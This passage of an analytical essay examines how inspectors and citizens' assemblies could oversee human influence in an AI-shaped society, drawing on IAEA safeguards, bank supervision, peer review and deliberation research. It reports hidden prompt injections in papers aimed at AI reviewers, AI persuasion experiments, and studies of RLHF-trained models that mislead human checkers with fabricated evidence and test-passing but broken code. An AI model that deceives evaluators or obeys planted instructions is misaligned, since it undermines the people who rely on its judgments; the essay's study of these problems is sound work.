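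Targeting also becomes less useful if plants learn what attracts inspectors. A plant that knows the regulator reacts to neighbors' complaints can pay the neighbors to keep quiet. The regulator could check for this by choosing, say, one visit in five at random and comparing the results with those of the visits she targeted. If she finds serious violations on 30 percent of the targeted visits and 10 percent of the random ones, her judgment is still helping her find them. If the two rates converge, the plants may have learned to avoid her attention.

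### The checklist that missed Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors used to work mainly from fixed criteria. Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, explains how the agency came to rely more on judgments about each country as a whole, and why some governments objected.

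From the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency had the right to verify all nuclear material in most countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but its inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that governments declared. In its report for 1990, the agency considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under its safeguards had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. Governments could learn almost nothing about undeclared material from that conclusion. In 1991, inspections ordered by the UN Security Council revealed a secret Iraqi weapons program, which included several methods of enriching uranium and the separation of plutonium in a laboratory. By one estimate, Iraq could have built a weapon by the autumn of 1993 if nobody had discovered the program.

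Even after that discovery, inspectors kept relying on the Safeguards Criteria, which many of them regarded as a checklist. Its 13 chapters covered different types of facility and other locations. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the criteria called for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The goal was to detect diversion within one month for the material easiest to turn into a weapon, and within a year for the least sensitive. Two countries with the same type of reactor received the same inspections at those reactors, whatever else each country could build.

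Under the newer approach, a team for each country works out the routes that country could take to obtain material for a bomb. One route might start with spent fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing in a research reactor's shielded workroom, and end at an undeclared plant that turns the plutonium into metal. The team then decides how to detect each step. Counting fuel and inspecting declared sites cover the first two, but the last requires other evidence, such as satellite images, trade data and technical publications.

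North Korea had already shown why such evidence matters. In 1992, inspectors checking its first declaration found signs that it had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to a hidden store of nuclear waste. The agency refused to confirm that the declaration was correct and complete, and asked to visit more sites.

The IAEA has also made its visits harder to predict. At some plants, operators submit time-stamped records of their activities, which they can't withdraw, and inspectors check a random selection. An operator that wants to cheat therefore has to submit a false record before it knows whether anyone will check it. By 2014, the agency had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 countries.

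None of this proves that inspectors find more secret programs by using judgment than they did by following the checklist. Nobody ran an experiment comparing the two, and a program the agency missed would not appear in its records. The Iraqi case shows only that checking declarations, however accurately, can't reveal what a government leaves out of them.

### Governments that feared arbitrary inspectors

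In 2012, several governments challenged the newer approach at the IAEA's board and its general conference. Russia accused the agency's staff of making decisions "behind closed doors". A year earlier, the board had relied largely on American intelligence in finding that Syria had broken its obligations, and some governments feared that rivals could steer inspections by supplying biased information. They also worried that judgments about a country's own system for tracking nuclear material would penalize developing countries, which often have weaker systems.

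Hibbs (2014) adds in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that senior staff who had worked for laboratories and agencies linked to the US government did much to guide the new system. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that the agency can't independently verify intelligence. It can ask questions based on intelligence, but needs more evidence before going further.

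Mayhew thinks the fear of bias is unfounded. The United States used falsified information to justify invading Iraq, and the agency quickly rejected that information as "not authentic." The agency also can't act on an allegation unless it names a place inspectors can visit. Hibbs points out that Russia itself has given the agency information about other countries when this suited its interests, but he thinks many of Russia's questions are good. Even an agency with an honest record can owe governments an explanation of how it chooses whom to suspect.

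The IAEA held six technical meetings with its members in 2014 and explained its judgments in more detail. One factor it considers, how well a government cooperates, sounded especially subjective. The agency said it would look at whether reports arrive complete and on time, how the government responds to questions, and whether it gives inspectors access and visas. Mayhew is satisfied that dates and records can settle most of this.

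That answer makes the judgment fairer but easier to game. A government could issue every visa within a week and answer every letter politely while hiding an enrichment plant. When the people being judged demand reasons, inspectors tend to turn their judgment back into a list of indicators. The agency likewise promised uniform procedures. In countries where it had not yet concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, it kept the Safeguards Criteria as its main basis for work at declared sites.

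By the end of 2019, the agency had customized plans for 131 countries, but the dispute over them continues. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia's *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the plans "merely an experiment" until the board receives a full report and decides on it. It also argued that the agency should rely only on information it is prepared to defend in open debate.

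A regulator of human influence would face the same conflict. If an inspector concludes that a company's managers have stopped thinking for themselves, the company will want to know why, and any explanation will help it prepare for the next visit. The IAEA's rule about allegations suggests a compromise. Inspectors could follow any hunch when deciding where to look, but the regulator would penalize a company only on evidence that others can check. This would limit the harm a prejudiced inspector can do, though it would also let a company escape punishment when the inspector is right but can't prove it.

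### Formulas that outperform experts

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty comparisons of expert judgment with simple statistical rules. Psychologists and other professionals had tried to predict outcomes such as how well students would do or which parolees would offend again. The rules nearly always did as well or better.

Grove, Zald and colleagues confirmed this in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, their 2000 analysis of 136 studies. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the method of comparison, the rules clearly won in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in only 6 to 16 percent. One advantage of a rule is that it always gives the same answer from the same facts, while a tired or distracted expert may not.

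A study of hiring comes closer to the situation of an inspector, who usually has an indicator and must decide when to overrule it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers ignore its recommendations. Another version of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covers 131 locations, reports that new workers stayed in the job about 15 percent longer because of the test. Hires were worse under managers who appeared to overrule the test more often, even when the applicants were similar. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test misses.

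Some of these exceptions may still have been right. A manager who makes two exceptions a year for excellent reasons and one who makes 20 on a whim would produce the same pattern. Meehl gave an example of a good exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But experts too often think they have found an exception like this.

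Someone who wants to escape a bad score has a reason to offer excuses. A company with a poor human-influence score could tell the inspector that it had just reorganized, that its best managers were on leave or that its logs undercounted in-person discussions. Some of these excuses would be true. A capable AI system could help the company work out which excuse each inspector is most likely to believe.

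### When the people being judged can adapt

Most patients in the psychological studies had no reason to study the formula, and job applicants had little chance to learn how the test scored their answers. Companies, however, would study an official indicator of human influence for years. The standard rule in the Nairobi experiment lost accuracy once participants could see it, and a similar loss could cancel the modest advantage that Grove and colleagues found.

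Yet the studies don't show that experts would resist deception any better than indicators do, because the patients and applicants were not trying especially hard to fool a psychologist or manager who might be watching for it. An interview can be easier to rehearse than a test, and a company can choose which employees the inspector meets first.

Mechanical rules also need past cases with known outcomes. Hoffman and colleagues could count how long each worker stayed, but no comparable record exists for societies in which humans lost influence. Experts need to learn the outcomes of their cases too. Haldane and Madouros stress that people acquire good rules of thumb through experience, but an inspector who never finds out whether her verdicts were right may become more confident over twenty years without becoming more accurate.

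Regulators could produce some of the missing feedback by occasionally investigating a company thoroughly and comparing the results with what ordinary inspectors wrote after a two-day visit. The comparison would show which inspectors to trust and which of their impressions were informative, but only if companies could not easily deceive the investigators.

Inspectors and formulas could also divide the work. People are good at noticing that a caseworker looks lost, and a formula can weigh such observations consistently. Inspectors could record and rate what they see before learning the company's official score, and a fixed rule could then combine their ratings. Companies would eventually learn which observations mattered, so the regulator would have to leave inspectors some freedom to report things the form doesn't cover.

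### The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank

Haldane and Madouros wanted bank regulators to rely on fewer rules and on more experienced supervisors. They argue that complicated rules lead people to focus on complying with the rules and lose sight of the bigger picture. Doctors who fear lawsuits, for instance, may send patients to hospital unnecessarily, protecting themselves but exposing the patients to infections. A supervisor with a shorter rulebook might pay more attention to the bank itself. But they concede in their speech that no regulator foresaw the financial crisis.

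Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though supervisors had noticed problems there. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. Worried depositors tried to withdraw their money almost all at once.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors had found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for that risk, but it failed before they had finished. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also describes how the bank gamed its internal model. When the model showed too much interest-rate risk,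 the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, instead of reducing the risk.

Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. That pressure protects banks from arbitrary supervisors, and governments wanted similar protection from arbitrary IAEA inspectors, but here it delayed action. The reader who commented on the blog post about disempowerment had warned that an organization can identify a problem and still respond too slowly. Planting errors to see whether supervisors notice them would not have revealed this delay.

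A rule might have triggered action sooner. Until regulators relaxed the requirements in 2019, a bank of this size had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimates that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 percent short of that requirement in December 2022. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only that year. He placed part of the blame on earlier policies, so his account isn't neutral, though the dates of the warnings are harder to dispute.

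A rule has an advantage in this case because nobody needs courage to apply it. A regulator of human influence could keep that advantage by deciding in advance what follows from an inspector's warning. For example, a company that had not corrected a serious finding within six months would automatically lose permission to automate further decisions of that kind. Inspectors would still use their judgment to issue the warning, but the company would no longer benefit from delay.

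### Reviewers who use AI

Scientists rely on one another's judgment to decide which papers to publish and which departments to fund. Metrics such as citation counts would be cheaper. In 2015 an independent review for British funders, *The Metric Tide*, compared metrics with the scores that expert panels had given the same publications, and concluded that metrics could not replace the panels. The metrics and the panels often disagreed about individual papers, but this doesn't show which was right, because nobody has an independent measure of a paper's quality.

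Reviewers also disagree with one another. The organizers of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, sent 882 papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the committees reached different decisions on 23 percent of the papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Some inconsistency makes judgment harder to optimize, since an author can't predict exactly what reviewers will favor. But it also helps anyone who can make many attempts, and AI reduces the work each attempt takes. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance each time, an author who submits ten such papers has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

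AI has since made a review weaker evidence that a person assessed the paper. Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. For ICLR 2026, another leading conference, the company Pangram classified about 21 percent of the reviews as entirely AI-written. Pangram sells detection software and its classifications can be wrong, but organizers could hardly treat the practice as rare.

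Some authors have tried to influence AI systems that officially had no part in reviewing their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling AI systems to review the papers favorably. A human reader would not have seen these instructions, and they could work only if a reviewer had handed the job to an AI system.

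An AI-assisted review can still be good, and some reviewers use a language model only to improve their English. But editors may think they have three independent opinions when two come from the same model. Regulators face a similar problem, because an inspector's signature on a report may be as weak as evidence of human attention as a manager's signature on an AI recommendation. They could ask inspectors to defend their findings in person, or have them write their first impressions at the site without AI, but busy inspectors may not have time for either.

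### Capture and cost

Inspectors can also come to serve the people they inspect. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out for German bank supervisors. An inspector who visits the same AI company for years needs its cooperation, comes to like its staff and may hope to work there. Moving inspectors between companies weakens these ties, but inspectors then lose some of the use of their experience with each company, which makes their judgment valuable. Assigning inspectors at random, as the Gujarat reform did with auditors, would also make biased ones easier to identify.

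Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 randomly assigned companies, and one approves 95 while the other approves 70. With a gap that large, they are almost certainly applying different standards. To find out whether the first is captured or careless, or the second too harsh, someone has to re-examine a sample of the same companies. If the whole office has become too friendly with the industry, its inspectors may agree perfectly, and only outsiders could discover the problem.

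Expert judgment is also expensive and slow. According to Hibbs, governments have asked the IAEA to verify more nuclear activity without wanting to pay for more routine inspections. In the five years before its 2014 report, the agency had to cover 14 percent more nuclear material and 136 additional facilities and other locations. Mayhew says the IAEA usually takes four to ten years to conclude for the first time that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By comparison, an AI company may replace its main system several times a year.

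If a proper visit takes two inspectors two weeks, it uses 20 working days of their combined time. An inspector who works 220 days a year can complete the equivalent of 11 visits, and an office with 100 inspectors can complete 1,100. With 50,000 companies to cover, the office would reach each one about once in 45 years. It would have to use indicators to choose which companies to visit, and a company that gamed the indicators would also be less likely to get a visit.

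If a fifth of the visits were assigned by lottery, every company would risk a visit, but the chance would be only about 1 in 227 each year. Even if a visit always exposed cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 227 times the yearly gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. Inspectors could instead make proper visits to only the few hundred institutions whose decisions affect the most people. Smaller companies would then escape almost all scrutiny, although together they might account for much of the influence that people lose.

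## Can public deliberation serve as the final check?

If a whole inspection office has become too friendly with the industry, somebody outside it has to notice. Ordinary citizens are natural candidates because they have no careers in the industry and serve only temporarily. They could do two jobs for a regulator of human influence.

One role for public deliberation is to decide what counts as human influence. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system assign beds, and patients get treated sooner. Some people would call this a loss of human influence. Others never wanted a person to assign beds and care only about who decides whether a ward closes. No indicator can settle this disagreement, because it is about what people value.

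The other job is to judge whether people still have the influence they want. A panel of citizens can get this wrong, and a company may want the panel to do so.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the first job. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this discriminated against the elderly and ignored medical urgency. Public consultations led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

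### How an assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who make recommendations on a public question. Members hear from experts and interest groups, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators and write the recommendations in their own words. For a youth assembly in Barcelona, the city sent 20,000 letters and drew 99 members from the 1,600 replies, according to Democracy Technologies' *Doing Deliberative Democracy Right*.

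A deliberative poll measures how discussion changes people's opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organizers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the poll again.

Some of these features make manipulation harder:

- Random selection makes it hard to plant members. Suppose a company controls 1,000 of a city's million residents, and organizers invite 20,000 at random. About 20 of the company's people get a letter. Even if all of them reply and only 8 percent of the others do, they will fill about one of 99 seats.
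- Members hear from more than one side. OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* recommends letting them choose some of the experts and advocates themselves, so a company that wins over the organizers' experts may still face others.
- Outsiders don't know whom to pressure. The OECD advises keeping small-group discussions private and naming members only after the process has ended, with their consent.

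None of this protects the briefing materials. If their author leaves out the strongest evidence against a company, members may never think to ask about it.

### A long weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from 47 US states met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Over four days they discussed more than 40 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part, according to Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, in *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*

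Democrats and Republicans both moderated their views on most of the issues. NORC's *America in One Room*, an account by the organization that recruited the participants, adds that Democrats' positive feelings toward Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' feelings toward Democrats by 14. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted, as Siu and Bradburn report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

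The poll is good evidence that a few days of balanced discussion can change what people think and do. But moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate, and the organizers were trying to inform the participants rather than mislead them.

A later poll in the series, about reforming American democracy, reveals a problem for the second job. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that the share of participants dissatisfied with American democracy fell 18 points to 54 percent during the discussions. American democracy had hardly changed in those few days, so taking part probably made people feel better about it. Members of an assembly on human influence might likewise overestimate how much influence people have, because experts and officials have just spent days listening to them. Organizers could reduce this risk by asking members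 to judge documented cases instead of giving a general impression.

### AI against expert persuaders

A capable AI system might persuade the judges of whatever suits its owner. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

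The human persuaders had reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to AI, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
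|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

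AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

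A large assembly wouldn't necessarily correct such errors. If each of 99 members independently has a 60 percent chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority has about a 98 percent chance of being right. The majority's chance falls to about 27 percent if a misleading presentation lowers each member's chance to 47 percent.

The experiments involved text conversations between strangers, typically lasting 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That decline wouldn't protect an assembly that votes on the last afternoon. Organizers could ask members to vote again some months later, but members would also forget some of the good evidence.

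### Models that learn to win approval

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that models can learn to mislead people without being told to. They trained small language models, now long out of date, with rewards that imitated human approval. Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers then hired people to check the answers and programs.

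After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 70 percent of wrong answers, up from 47 percent. They accepted 48 percent of wrong programs, up from 30 percent. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

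People had only three minutes to check an answer about a passage of several thousand words, while an assembly would have days. But haste can't explain the change, because people spent at least as long checking the trained models' work as the earlier versions'. The problem was what the training rewarded, since models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

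*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported a similar pattern. After training on feedback, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. But in a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric and weasel words. A company could produce the same effect by having its AI system rehearse testimony before simulated citizens and keeping whatever they liked best.

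### Hearing both sides

An assembly hears opposing advocates, whereas most people in the persuasion experiments heard only one side. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a partial comparison. In that study, 4,088 Americans chatted with AI models either about travel or about 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the one in Dallas. The models had no instructions to persuade.

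On average, the polls and the chats about the proposals moved opinions in similar directions. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats didn't. Talking with opponents may therefore narrow partisan gaps when talking with a chatbot doesn't, although poll participants also had much more time. The study can't show whether a group would resist an AI system that was trying to deceive it.

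The experiments on debate between AI systems suggest that hearing an opponent helps judges, but only if the opponent is good enough. Organizers could give each side the same word count and time, since AI lost its lead over the coached debaters under similar limits. Coached debaters still moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people. A patients' group facing a hospital's AI-written case would therefore need skilled help even with equal time.

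The patients' group could use AI too, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. That would be a serious problem if the assembly were judging one of those companies.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people find common ground. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues explain how it works:

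1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the winner of this simulated election.
4. Members criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators more than 56 percent of the time, and that groups were less divided afterward. But the Habermas Machine optimizes for approval, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments did. Participants can at least recognize whether a statement reflects their own opinion, which is easier than checking a program. A statement meant to summarize a thousand opinions is much harder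 to check. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand people into tables of ten and combining the results in stages, so that participants can inspect each stage.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine also doesn't supply any information. It is therefore more useful for deciding what counts as human influence than for finding out whether people have it. To help a group find that out, a mediator has to get members to share what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 138 three-person groups that had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could work out the right choice only by pooling its information.

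Without help, 33 percent of the groups agreed on the right candidate, no more than if every group had picked one at random. With an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and questioned hasty agreement, 57 percent did. The facilitator didn't know which candidate was right, so it couldn't simply lead them to the answer.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants strongly preferred having one. One facilitator, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, led groups to give more to an animal-welfare charity than groups without AI did. The paper warns that a supposedly neutral facilitator can steer a decision just by summarizing. An assembly therefore shouldn't treat its members' satisfaction as evidence that a facilitator is neutral. It could instead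 give the same question to several groups, some with AI facilitators and some with human ones, and compare their decisions.

### Keeping persuaders away from the judges

Random selection protects an assembly better against bribery than against persuasion. A company can't bribe a whole city in secret, but its AI system could talk to most residents, including everyone who later receives an invitation.

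Organizers can ask members of an assembly to leave their phones outside for a weekend, but this is much less practical when the assembly meets over several months. It also would not keep out AI-written arguments, because experts can use AI to prepare their testimony. Members could ask the experts to answer questions without assistance, which might at least reveal whether they understand their own evidence.

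Another option is to train the judges. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the role of a language model in training had 42 percent lower odds of giving in to an AI persuader. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37 percent of a trained group would. But trained people gave in less often in every scenario, including a charity appeal that the study treats as ethical. Training may therefore make people more stubborn without making them much better at recognizing deception, and a stubborn assembly could also dismiss honest evidence.

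### When the public has already changed

All these precautions come too late if AI has changed what people know and want before the assembly meets. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a small scale. Players repeatedly described the same abstract shape to random partners and gradually settled on similar descriptions. The researchers varied how many players were AI agents.

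When an eighth of the players were AI agents, the shared descriptions referred to familiar things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When three quarters were AI agents, the shared descriptions became lists of geometric parts, using words such as "triangle" and "square". Agreement was about equally strong in both cases, so measuring it wouldn't have revealed that AI had changed what the groups agreed on. The AI agents started out with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI but gradually gave in as it became the norm.

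Describing a shape is very different from deciding how much power people should have, and few people would defend their description of a shape on principle. But if political ideas changed in a similar way, an assembly would have trouble noticing, because its members and any control group would come from the same changed public. If people had come to think of approving an AI recommendation as making a decision, an assembly might conclude that people had plenty of influence in an office where nobody ever disagreed with the computer.

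Repeating an old assembly's review could show whether people's standards have shifted. Suppose an assembly in 2026 reviews 50 hospital decisions and finds too little human influence in 30 of them. In 2036, a new assembly reviews the same files and finds too little in only 10. Changes at the hospitals can't explain the difference, because the evidence is the same. Chance could explain a small difference but probably not one this large, so people's standards have almost certainly shifted.

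The comparison wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse, because people can have good reasons to care less about who assigns hospital beds. The new assembly could read the old one's reasons and explain where it disagrees. The comparison works only if someone records enough judgments before the public changes much. The deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used date from 2019 to 2023, so most of them record opinions from before chatbots became popular.

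### The power to act on a verdict

An assembly can reach the right verdict without changing any public decision. OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview* describes a process in which the public authority has to respond to each recommendation with reasons, but the response can be a refusal. With a capable AI system, an agency could produce a well-argued refusal in minutes. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organizers, says the most important task is making sure that an assembly influences public decisions.

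As a final check on human influence, an assembly would need more power than that:

- It would meet on a fixed schedule, so that the government or company under review couldn't prevent it from meeting.
- It could order inspections and demand records, instead of relying on what the company chose to present.
- An unfavorable verdict would take effect unless elected representatives publicly voted to overturn it. For example, a hospital might have to stop automating further decisions for a year.
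- It would have secure funding and its own staff. OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* also recommends access to databases for random selection and paid leave for members.

Giving the assembly more power also gives companies more reason to manipulate it, as Campbell's law would predict. One way to limit their gain is to let an unfavorable verdict trigger action without letting a favorable one cancel any other check. A company that fools the assembly would then still face inspections. A company might also try to win an unfavorable verdict against a rival, so the rival should be able to appeal to a second assembly with new members.

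Even with legal power, the assembly may be unable to enforce its verdicts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because institutions can't run without them. If a hospital has dismissed everyone who knows how to assign beds, switching off its AI system would endanger patients, so the government would probably ignore an order to do it. The hospital could keep enough trained staff to take over, and it could rehearse by switching the system off one ward at a time. If the rehearsals begin to fail, the assembly is losing its power to enforce a verdict, even if its legal power hasn't changed.
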